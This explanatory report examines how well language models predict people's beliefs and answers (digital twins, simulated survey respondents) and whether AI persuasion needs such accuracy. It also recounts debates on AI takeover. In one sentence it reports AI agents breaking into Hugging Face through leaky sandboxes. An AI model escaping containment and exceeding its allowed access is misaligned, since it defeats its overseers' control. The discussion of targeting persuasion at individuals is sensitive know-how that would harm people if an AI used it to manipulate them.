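# How accurately language models understand people, and whether AI persuasion depends on it

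## The dispute over what text teaches a model about people

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. They are trained on much of the public internet, and they learn a good deal about the people who wrote it. A current system will give a plausible answer when asked how a retired farmer is likely to feel about an inheritance tax, or what might reassure a nervous flyer. A language model's *model of people* is whatever it has learned that lets it predict what people believe, want, choose or say. Researchers disagree about how accurate that model of people is, and about how much its accuracy matters when someone uses the system to try to change the mind of a particular person chosen in advance.

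The argument about people is modeled on an older argument about physics. The best-known skeptic in the older argument is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was for years chief AI scientist at Meta. He now chairs AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models, so he has a commercial stake in the answer. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him telling an audience in April that systems which manipulate language "are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world." He thinks they lack a *world model*, a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A machine with a world model can plan, because it can compare the results of different actions before taking any of them.

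LeCun bases his view that text cannot supply this partly on a rough calculation, which he gave TIME in January 2024. A language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has received roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much. The interviewer objected that the text contains the whole history of human knowledge, while the child's eyes take in mostly basic facts about space. LeCun answered that most human knowledge never gets into text, since people acquire it in infancy, before they can speak.

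This view also supports an argument about safety, that a system cannot carry out a dangerous plan in the world if it cannot foresee what its actions will do there. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction at a Seoul press briefing in October. LeCun said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and complained that it does not understand the real world well enough. He has other reasons for confidence too. He told TIME that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and said in Seoul that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. But at Brown he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous." On a fair reading, then, the argument rules out harm that takes planning but leaves room for accidents.

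Even that narrower argument has a gap, because plenty of harm requires no understanding of physics. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, entirely through software. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun blames such incidents on poor oversight and on "leaky" sandboxes, the enclosures that should have kept the agents isolated. He may well be right about the cause, but the break-in happened before anyone had solved physical understanding.

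Influence is another case of this kind. To talk someone into a bad loan, a system needs a model of people, but it doesn't need to know how a cup falls. Text is a much better record of people than of physics. People write constantly about what they believe and want, and they argue in public, often with the other side's answer directly underneath, but hardly anyone writes down the forces on a falling cup. A persuader also acts through sentences, which language models already produce, whereas a robot has to turn its plan into movements of many joints.

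LeCun's byte count is a much weaker argument here, because most of what a child sees has no bearing on what a stranger thinks about pensions. 박 records a remark that is also weaker here, that outside mathematics and software current AI only replays knowledge humanity has already accumulated. That might be reassuring about new weapons, but it is less so about persuasion, because that knowledge includes a great many sales pitches and campaign speeches.

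The reply also has weak points. Text shows what people write, which is not always what they think or do, and it includes little from people who rarely write. Some of the unwritten knowledge LeCun has in mind is also about people. Infants, for example, respond to faces and voices long before they can read. A skeptic can therefore argue that a language model's understanding of people is shallow too.

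### What "shallow" means

Here, a model of something is *shallow* when its predictions hold in familiar cases but fail when the situation changes, because they rely on surface associations rather than causes. Critics use the word loosely, which makes their claim impossible to test.

In the false belief task, a classic test from developmental psychology, Sally puts her marble in a basket, and somebody moves it to a box without her seeing. The right answer to where she will look for it is the basket, and a test-taker can reach it in two ways. One is to reason that Sally wants the marble, believes it is in the basket, and so will go there. The other is to apply a rule of thumb, that people look for things where they last saw them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a test-taker can pass using only the rule,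 without attributing any belief to Sally.

Now suppose a friend phones Sally and tells her the marble has been moved to the box. By the rule of thumb, she will still look in the basket, because that is where she last saw the marble. But the call changed what she believes, so anyone who follows the causes will expect her to look in the box.

Psychologists use *theory of mind* for the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants, and to use that to predict or explain their behavior. Moore and colleagues call it *causal* when it treats mental states as causes of behavior, and *associative* when it only maps cues to likely behavior. A persuader who wants Sally to open the box can work out from a causal account, but not from an associative one, that they should tell her where the marble is. *Planning theory of mind* means finding out what someone believes and wants, then using it to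 plan how to change their mind. It is close to LeCun's world model, with a person in place of the physical world. The state is what the person believes and wants, the action is a message, and the next state is what the person believes afterwards.

Language models have had the kind of trouble the definition describes. They answered written versions of the false belief task correctly, but Moore and colleagues recount that later studies found the models' answers inconsistent when experimenters altered the stories slightly. However, the earliest of those findings date from 2023, and models have changed a great deal since.

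The cleanest example involving physical objects comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems that weren't in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (an R² above 0.9999).

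Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned what causes the motion. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three of the five left out the distance, and one made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

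The experiment proves that a model can predict almost perfectly without grasping the cause of what it predicts. It cannot settle whether a large language model has the same defect, about planets or about people, because the network was tiny by current standards, with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and was trained on simulated coordinates rather than text.

The same paper suggests how to look for the defect. A model that has learned the real structure of a situation should make the same prediction for any two cases that share an underlying state, however different they look, and should typically make different predictions when the underlying states differ, even if the cases look alike. In Sally's case, the prediction should be the same whether she hears about the marble in a phone call or reads about it in a handwritten note, but it should change if the one sentence in which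 she gets the news is deleted.

Vafa and colleagues also found a hint of why a model's understanding might be shallow. They trained networks on move sequences from the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board itself. The reconstructed boards often had errors, but the legal next moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. The networks had recovered enough of the board to continue the game. A language model might likewise learn just enough about people to continue their sentences, and fail to distinguish two voters who oppose a tax in the same words for unrelated reasons. This is a conjecture drawn from a board game, but an experimenter could test it by finding an argument that would move only one of the two voters and checking whether the model can tell which.

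### Physical competence in late 2026

The phrase "completely helpless" was strong in April 2026 and out of date by November. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practiced each task for five episodes, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

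Scores varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none ever finished loading the laundry. These results fit fairly well with LeCun's more careful statement from October, reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), that robots still struggle with household tasks that a 10-year-old can do without training.

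Such scores also depend on how the model is connected to the robot. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that handled the movement. So the physical premise of the skeptical argument is now half true at best, and becoming less true. None of this bears directly on people, because a model's skill at controlling a robot doesn't show how well it judges what a listener wants to hear.

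### Persuasion and its measurement

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, distinguishes *persuasion* from *manipulation*, which people often confuse, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. The line is harder to draw in practice, because a persuader can say only true things while leaving out whatever would weaken the case, and a survey taken afterwards will record the change of opinion however it happened. This report uses *influence* to cover both.

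To find out whether a conversation changed anyone's mind, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They randomly assign some participants to a *control group*, which does not receive the persuasion attempt, and compare the two groups' averages. The difference is the *persuasive effect*. Simon describes a British experiment that found an effect of around 10 points on an attitude scale from 0 to 100. When the outcome is a percentage, such as the share of people who intend to vote for a candidate, the effect is measured in *percentage points*. A rise from 40% to 44% is four percentage points, but also a 10 percent increase.

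Studies of prediction more often give a *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. A model that predicts exactly twice the true effect of every message has a perfect correlation of 1 with the truth, so a high correlation does not mean that the predictions are right. A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that allows for chance in who was sampled. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. When the interval around an effect includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

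How accurately a language model models people and how much accuracy it needs to influence them are separate questions. Anyone who concludes that a shallow model cannot persuade, or that a model that persuades must understand its listener, has assumed that persuasion requires accuracy. Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing why it moved that way, and for some purposes that was enough. There is already some evidence that influencing people may not require a deep understanding of them either. Moore and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, a model since superseded, did no better than chance when it had to discover a simulated listener's hidden beliefs and wants, yet it persuaded people. In the British experiment that Simon describes, tailoring answers to the individual added little. Accuracy may also be of little use if Simon is right that the hard part is getting someone's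 attention in the first place.

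## Choosing what the model must predict and how to score it

Before testing how well a language model understands people, an evaluator has to decide what it should predict. Suppose a campaign wants to raise support for a new tram line, on a scale from 0 to 100, and has written a leaflet in favor of it. The campaign could ask a model for any of four things:

- the average answer of a group: how much does this town support the tram line?
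- the answer of one person: how much does this resident support it?
- the average effect of the message: how many points does the leaflet add across everyone who reads it?
- the effect of the message on one person: how many points does it add for this resident?

Write Yᵢ(0) for the support of person i without the leaflet and Yᵢ(1) for their support after reading it. The individual effect is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and the *average treatment effect* is the mean of those differences. Average effects are enough for picking the one leaflet that works best on the whole town. But a campaign that wants to choose whom to send it to, or which of several leaflets each resident should get, needs the individual effects. (If a leaflet moved everyone by the same amount, there would be nothing to gain from choosing. *Effect heterogeneity* is the term for how much the effect differs from person to person.)

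Individual effects are also the hardest to check, because nobody can both read the leaflet and not read it. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that simulation removes this obstacle, since a researcher can put the same simulated person in both conditions. But Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, found that changing the treatment in the prompt can also change what sort of person the model simulates, so the two conditions may not contain the same person. Adding to the prompt that a resident has read a leaflet about trams, for example, might lead the model to simulate someone who was already keener on public transport.

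With real people, experimenters can usually estimate only the average effect among people with the same known characteristics x, written τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. They do this by comparing people who got the message with similar people in the control group.

### Right about groups, wrong about people

In this invented example, a predictor has swapped the two residents of each district.

| Resident | True support, without → with leaflet | True effect | Predicted support, without → with leaflet | Predicted effect |
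|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (north) | 30 → 50 | +20 | 50 → 40 | −10 |
| Ben (north) | 50 → 40 | −10 | 30 → 50 | +20 |
| North average | 40 → 45 | +5 | 40 → 45 | +5 |
| Cem (south) | 60 → 60 | 0 | 80 → 90 | +10 |
| Dee (south) | 80 → 90 | +10 | 60 → 60 | 0 |
| South average | 70 → 75 | +5 | 70 → 75 | +5 |

The predictor gets every average right, including the average effect. But if the campaign can afford only two leaflets and trusts the predictor, it will send them to Ben and Cem, whose support will fall by 5 points on average. Sending them to two residents chosen at random would have raised the recipients' support by 5 points on average, and sending them to Ada and Dee would have raised it by 15.

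*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested *digital twins*, which are language models given detailed data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. One task tested framing, which is whether people respond differently to the same facts worded differently. The twins' average effect was 0.94 standard deviations, fairly near the human 0.76, but the correlation between twins and their humans within each condition was 0.003. On another task, the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the twelve tasks studied, but the average effect had the wrong sign. Accuracy on one target, such as the average effect, is therefore weak evidence about accuracy on another, such as individual answers.

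Knowing what someone will do is also different from knowing what would change their behavior. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analyzed an experiment in which New York community college students got texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%. Targeting the students least likely to file did very poorly, because reminders had less effect on them. The best policy gave priority to students with a middling chance of filing. Reminding half the students, chosen this way, would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for a random half.

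The digital twins in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) predicted how effective a particular person would say a message was. People can admire an advertisement without changing their minds, so predicting their answer is not the same as predicting whether the message would persuade them.

### The scores

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between prediction and truth, MAE = (1/n) Σ|ŷᵢ − yᵢ|, where yᵢ is person i's answer and ŷᵢ the prediction. For support without the leaflet, the predictor in the table has an MAE of 20 points. Some researchers turn this into an accuracy, 1 − MAE/range, which can look high even when predictions are poor. It is 0.80 here, although the predictor has mixed up all the neighbors, and random guessing scored 0.629 in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025).

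*Correlation across people* measures whether the predictor knows who scores higher than whom:

r = Σ(ŷᵢ − m̂)(yᵢ − m) / √[Σ(ŷᵢ − m̂)² · Σ(yᵢ − m)²]

where m̂ and m are the average prediction and the average answer. MAE and correlation can disagree. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Predictions of 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are predictions of 3 and 5, but only the latter put the two people in the right order.

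Correlation can also mislead. In the table, the correlation between predicted and true support without the leaflet is 0.38 because the predictor correctly rates southerners as liking the tram more, even though it ranks each pair of neighbors backwards. Within each district the correlation is −1, and so is the correlation between predicted and true effects across all four residents. If the correlation is calculated across many questions answered by one person, a model can score well just by identifying the statements almost everybody agrees with.

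*Error in the average treatment effect* is |τ̂ − τ|, the gap between the predicted average effect and the one measured in an experiment. It is zero in the table.

All these scores have a limit below perfection, since people do not answer consistently themselves. The *noise ceiling* is the best score a predictor could reach given that inconsistency. Evaluators often ask participants the same questions twice and report

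normalized accuracy = model's accuracy / accuracy of people's first answers as a prediction of their second.

If a model's accuracy is 0.72 and people's is 0.82, dividing the first by the second gives the model a normalized score of 0.88. For correlations, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) uses the standard result that the ceiling is the square root of the measurement's reliability, or √(r_human × r_model) if the model's predictions also vary between versions. With a reliability of 0.64 and a perfectly stable model, the ceiling is 0.8, so a correlation of 0.4 is half the maximum. Dividing by the ceiling is fair to the model, but it doesn't remove credit for guessing. A random guesser with an accuracy of 0.63 would get a normalized score of 0.77 in the accuracy example.

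### Realistic answers can go with wrong effects

Researchers can check a model's predicted answers with a survey, but checking predicted effects takes an experiment, so they often treat realistic answers as a sign that the predicted effects will be right too. Li and Ji tested this assumption in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (April 2026), using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 psychological interventions about climate change or none. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each participant's profile and the text of any intervention the person received. The models then predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and effort on a task that got trees planted.

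On individual answers, the models' mean absolute error was 24.3 to 26.1 points, slightly worse than the 23.0 and 23.7 of two simple regressions. But they missed the average effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Li and Ji fitted the regressions to results from every arm of the same experiment, while the models had to predict those results without seeing any. The main finding doesn't depend on this comparison, though. Across countries, the correlation between the models' error on answers and their error on effects was only 0.10.

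Tuning the prompt usually made predictions of an intervention's effect less accurate. Li and Ji chose among prompts using only people who had received no intervention, much as a campaign would have to before sending anything out. The prompt with the lowest mean absolute error (MAE) on these people included the real answers of six similar people. It increased the error in predicted effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome, and for Claude's predictions about tree planting the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. This happened even though the six people were in the same experimental condition, which gave the prompt some evidence about the effect. A different prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their behavior, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but it would not have been chosen because its MAE was higher.

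Part of the explanation is that people's answers differ by tens of points, while a message typically moves them by a few. If a leaflet added five points to everyone's support, a predictor that ignored the leaflet would add at most five points to its MAE. The models also seemed to overstate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation of them. When Li and Ji reversed the argument of an intervention, GPT-4o-mini's predictions of attitudes generally followed, but its predictions of action showed no consistent direction. That is a worrying gap for anyone who wants votes or donations. All three models were small, and newer ones have replaced them, so the size of these errors may well have changed, but missing a small effect would still add little to a model's MAE.

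### How much human data a model is worth

An error of 25 points is hard to interpret on its own. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, proposed a more intuitive unit in January, *equivalent sample size*. They train an ordinary statistical predictor on data from N people, measure its expected error e_N on other people, and increase N until it does at least as well as the language model:

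N* = min{N : e_N ≤ e_LLM}

Gao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, now long superseded, on a large US household survey. The model saw details such as a person's age, job, education and state. A random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) needed data from at least 590 people to match GPT-4 at predicting whether someone owned their home. It needed at least 41 for drinking and 17 for hourly wages. For smoking, they could not rule out that one person's data was enough. These figures are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals, and they depend on the predictor GPT-4 is compared with, since a worse one needs more data and makes GPT-4 look better. Even so, the figures vary widely for four facts about the same people.

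Those results concern individual answers, but the method extends to effects. Let T be 1 for people who got the message and 0 for the rest, and let π be the probability of getting it. Replace each person's answer Y with

Ỹ = Y(T − π) / [π(1 − π)]

If a coin flip decides who gets the leaflet, this means doubling the answers of those who got it and multiplying everyone else's by −2. In the north district, average answers of 45 with the leaflet and 40 without it become 90 and −80, whose mean is 5, the true average effect. An evaluator can therefore score predicted effects against Ỹ without seeing anyone in both conditions. The method adds a lot of noise, so it needs large samples. Gao and colleagues set out this extension but reported no results from it.

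### How tests mislead

A model's training data may already contain the results it is asked to predict. A model that has only memorized published results is not much help in predicting how people will respond to a new campaign leaflet. In a study by Peng and colleagues, for example, digital twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, therefore require "no training leakage", meaning no overlap between the training data and the test data. Evaluators can meet this condition by testing only on material published after the training data ends. Gao and colleagues did this by using survey data released in October 2024 to test a model whose training data stopped in April 2023.

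Weak baselines also make a model look better than it is. Random guessing is the weakest, and a better test also compares the model with a regression on demographics and with the same model given no information about the person. In the study by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 0.734 with no information about the individual and 0.748 with their answers to over 500 questions, so most of its advantage over guessing came from general knowledge about people.

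Results also depend on the choice of prompt and settings. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people in 252 defensible ways. The real correlation between two of their attitudes was 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The human figure is itself uncertain with so few people, but Cummins also reran a well-known 2023 study in 66 ways, and its agreement with human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tries many prompts and reports the best one can reach almost any conclusion. The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one part of the data and score it on another, though Li and Ji's experience suggests this helps only if the score used to choose the prompt matches the target.

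Finally, correlation doesn't measure whether predicted effects are the right size. The simulations by Ashokkumar and colleagues that Li and Ji cite ranked effects well but exaggerated them. A campaign could still use such predictions to pick the best of ten leaflets, but not to decide whether any leaflet is worth the printing costs.

### What counts as validation

Most researchers show that a model resembles people in one setting and then trust it in a similar one. In *This human study did not involve human subjects* (February 2026), Hullman, Broska and colleagues call this heuristic validation and argue that it cannot rule out systematic error in the new setting. Avoiding leakage and having a low error rate aren't enough, because the errors may correlate with whatever the researcher is studying. They cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate still biased an estimate by roughly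 30%, and the estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

They prefer *statistical calibration*, which uses a sample of real answers to correct the simulated ones. For an average, the corrected estimate is

human mean − λ × (model's mean for those same people − model's mean for a larger group)

where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. If the smaller sample represents the larger group, the model's average bias cancels out, however bad the model is. The gains so far are modest. In one case, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra people.

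This standard is right for scientists but probably too strict for persuaders, who only need to do better than they would without the model. Hullman and colleagues accept uncalibrated simulation for exploratory work, such as screening many designs before testing a few on people. A campaign could screen leaflets the same way.

Calibration also does little for targeting. Wang and colleagues point out that real answers can correct a model's average error but cannot add information about individuals that its predictions lack. A more direct check is to have the model predict whom a new message will move most, assign the message at random, and see whether it moves those people more than the rest. Athey and colleagues made this kind of comparison with conventional machine learning and found that reminders worked better on students with above-median predicted effects than on the others, by about three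 to five percentage points.

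## Testing predictions of survey answers and personal traits

Most of the evidence on how well models understand people comes from surveys, because survey answers are easy to check. Current models predict groups' answers fairly well, but they predict individuals' answers much less accurately than some headline figures suggest.

### How researchers make simulated respondents

The method goes back to Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*. For each participant in an American election survey, they wrote a short first-person description with details such as race, age, party and ideology, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, complete a sentence about how that person had voted. They called the result a *silicon sample*, and its votes closely matched the participants'. This was impressive at the time, but the test was fairly easy, since anyone who knows an American's party and ideology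 can usually guess their vote.

*Simulated respondents* are answers that a language model gives in the role of survey participants. The basic recipe has changed less than the models have. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe a recent version that they built for the polling firm Verasight:

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from US census data, which gave each one's age, sex, race, education, income and location.
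2. The census doesn't ask about politics, so they used about 15,000 real interviews to train regressions that guessed each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits.
3. They put all of this into a prompt and asked GPT-5.4 how likely the person was to give each possible answer to a question. (Many researchers ask for a single answer instead.)
4. They weighted the answers to match the population, as pollsters do with real ones, and added them up.

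For a digital twin, the researcher replaces the census profile with an interview or several hundred survey answers from one real person.

### Good averages from distorted groups

On broad questions about groups, the newest models do well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) scores predictions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the predicted and true share of each answer:

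TVD = ½ Σ|p̂ₖ − pₖ|

With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had a distance of about 0.06 on opinion surveys, meaning that about six in every hundred answers would have to change for the predicted shares to be right. They got the direction of differences between groups right 83% and 81% of the time, respectively, slightly better than the 77% for an ordinary statistical model using demographics. Always predicting no difference would have scored 50%, because the scoring counts that prediction as half right.

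Verasight's pipeline predicted group answers much more accurately on some questions than on others. It missed by about two points on approval of President Trump and on voting intentions for Congress, roughly as much as a second real poll would have. But it missed by 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, and by 11.0 on a question about the federal budget. The average error across 16 questions was 6.6 points. Increasing the sample from 500 simulated people to 5,000 only reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7, because the errors came from the method rather than from chance. An earlier version using GPT-5.2 missed by an average of 14.5 points across 52 questions on subjects such as health care and education.

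Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to report that simulated surveys fail. Still, the pattern is plausible. A model may well have learned from the thousands of published polls on presidential approval, but it can't have learned from polls about events after its training.

Even when the average is right, the simulated group often differs from the real one. Pew Research Center says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree. A 2026 revision of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurements of this. It used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 1,052 Americans. When the model knew only a participant's age, gender, race, ideology and party, the standard deviation of its answers was 70% of the participants'.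 The model also relied too heavily on politics. The average correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology was 0.57 in the simulation and 0.26 among the participants.

The last figure is part of a wider problem with how simulated beliefs fit together. Political scientists call a belief system *constrained* when knowing one of a person's opinions lets you guess the others. One way to measure constraint is to find the single dimension that accounts for as much of the variation in answers as possible (the first principal component) and see how much that is. If every pair among n questions had the same correlation ρ, the share would be

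[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For 52 questions, this gives 14% when ρ is 0.12 and 37% when ρ is 0.36. Park and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.12 among real people and 0.36 among simulated people on their own set of questions. The actual shares were 14% for real people and 43% for simulated people.

Other models show the same pattern. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared simulated answers from 28 models with real answers to 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Constraint was substantially higher in the simulations. Controlling for demographic traits reduced constraint much more in the models than in people, which suggests that demographics accounted for too much of the constraint in the simulated opinions. The models also overemphasized the main dimension of disagreement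 and missed secondary ones.

Overestimating how closely beliefs are linked could matter more to a persuader than an error in the average. Suppose a conservative farmer opposes a wind farm because of the noise but has no objection to climate policy. A model that links beliefs too closely may predict that he also doubts climate science, which could lead the persuader to argue about something the farmer already accepts.

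Verasight found what looks like the opposite distortion. Its simulated Democrats did not lean far enough left, and its simulated Republicans did not lean far enough right, with average errors of 13.8 and 11.7 points. The difference may arise because Verasight asked for probabilities, which can blur a clear preference, and because its regressions may have given some simulated people a party and a past vote that rarely go together. If so, a campaign could not apply the same correction to every simulation.

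### What 85% accuracy means

The most cited evidence on individuals is from the original 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues. An AI spent about two hours interviewing each of the 1,052 participants about their life story and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and had it predict that person's answers to 177 questions.

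The well-known 85% is a normalized accuracy, meaning the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The twins matched participants' actual answers 68.85% of the time, while participants repeated their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Twins given only a few demographic facts scored 71% on the same normalized scale, so the two-hour interview added 14 points.

Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders could not tell how far the interviews had covered the survey's questions. The 2026 revision partly addresses this. The researchers compared every interview question with every survey question and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar. On the remaining questions, Claude Opus 5.5 matched participants' answers 60.4% of the time when given their demographics, 69.4% when given the interview, and 72.8% when given both the interview and survey answers. Participants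 repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

By the researchers' count, the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. A participant might mention being enrolled in school, for instance, and the model can infer that a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Making such inferences is a skill a persuader could use, but it is different from predicting how someone will react to something new.

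### The Columbia twins

Peng and colleagues, most of whom work at Columbia University, ran that harder test. Their study built on *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset for which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and much else. Answering them took each person almost two and a half hours. The first twins made from these answers looked about as good as Park's. They were 71.7% accurate on questions held back for testing, or 88% of the participants' own consistency. But random guessing scored 59.2%, and many of the test questions came from famous experiments that could have appeared in a model's training data.

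Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share particular news articles. The correlation across people between a twin's answer and its human's averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins that knew only 14 demographic facts. But the extra data beyond demographics made no detectable difference to how close the twins' answers were, on average, to their humans' answers.

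They sorted the errors into five distortions. The first is *insufficient individuation*, where twins differ too little from one another and from the generic model. In *stereotyping*, a twin's answers reflect the person's demographics more than the individual. *Representation bias* makes twins more accurate for some groups, here people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. *Ideological biases* shift the twins' political answers away from those of the people they model. In the earlier test by Toubia and colleagues, for example, about 45% of participants supported more deportations of people in the country illegally, but only 26% of their twins did. Columbia DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025) adds that richer descriptions of people can make simulated opinion more progressive, although one would hope that more information would reduce the bias.

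The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*, meaning that twins know more and make fewer mistakes than the people they represent. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins answered correctly, compared with about 10% of the humans. A persuader who relied on such a twin might leave out a fact that would have changed the listener's mind, assuming the listener already knew it.

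Park and colleagues repeated several of the Columbia tests with a newer system, Claude Opus 5.5. A simulation based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time but with the actual person only 61% of the time, so the lack of individuation remained. When the simulation also had the person's interview and survey answers, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The added data also reduced stereotyping and the accuracy gaps by education and income, and neither simulation had much of a partisan lean. Hyper-rationality did not improve. Four of the five distortions therefore seem to be at least partly fixable with enough of the right information about a person.

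Five researchers on Park's study also have a commercial interest in its positive results. Three co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behavior, a fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded a similar company. They designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. Outside researchers can apply for access to the survey answers but not the interviews, so they still can't fully check the most favorable result.

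### Twins made from ordinary panel data

Two 2026 studies used panels, which survey the same people year after year. Like the records that a company or political party might already hold, these panels were not designed for making twins.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel. The models were given up to 766 of each person's answers and predicted 183 others from the same year. Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%, and its correlation across people in that configuration was 0.502. Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.590, which is about three times the Columbia figure.

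Kinzinger and Hartmann also ran Qwen 3 with no information about the person, and it scored 65% to 66%, compared with 76.2% with the full record in the same setup. The improvement was greatest on questions where the model did badly without personal data. Choosing the most informative questions for the prompt worked no better than choosing at random, so accuracy depended mainly on how many answers the model had. Accuracy fell when they replaced the raw answers with a written summary, apparently because summaries lose detail. For example, one person had answered "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, to a question about getting annoyed when others take their attention away. The summary said only that she doesn't react annoyed.

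The Dutch results are much less encouraging. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the LISS panel, a survey of Dutch households. They gave models 34 background facts about each person and, in the fuller versions, a profile and relevant answers from before 2023. The models then predicted the person's later answers. On the panel's regular surveys, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly with no personal information. The best result with personal information was 53.6%, from Gemini 3 Flash.

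Personal data made each twin's answers only slightly more like those of its own human, but it brought the overall distribution of answers a good deal closer to that of the Dutch public. The distance between the simulated and real distributions, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 0.530 to 0.301.

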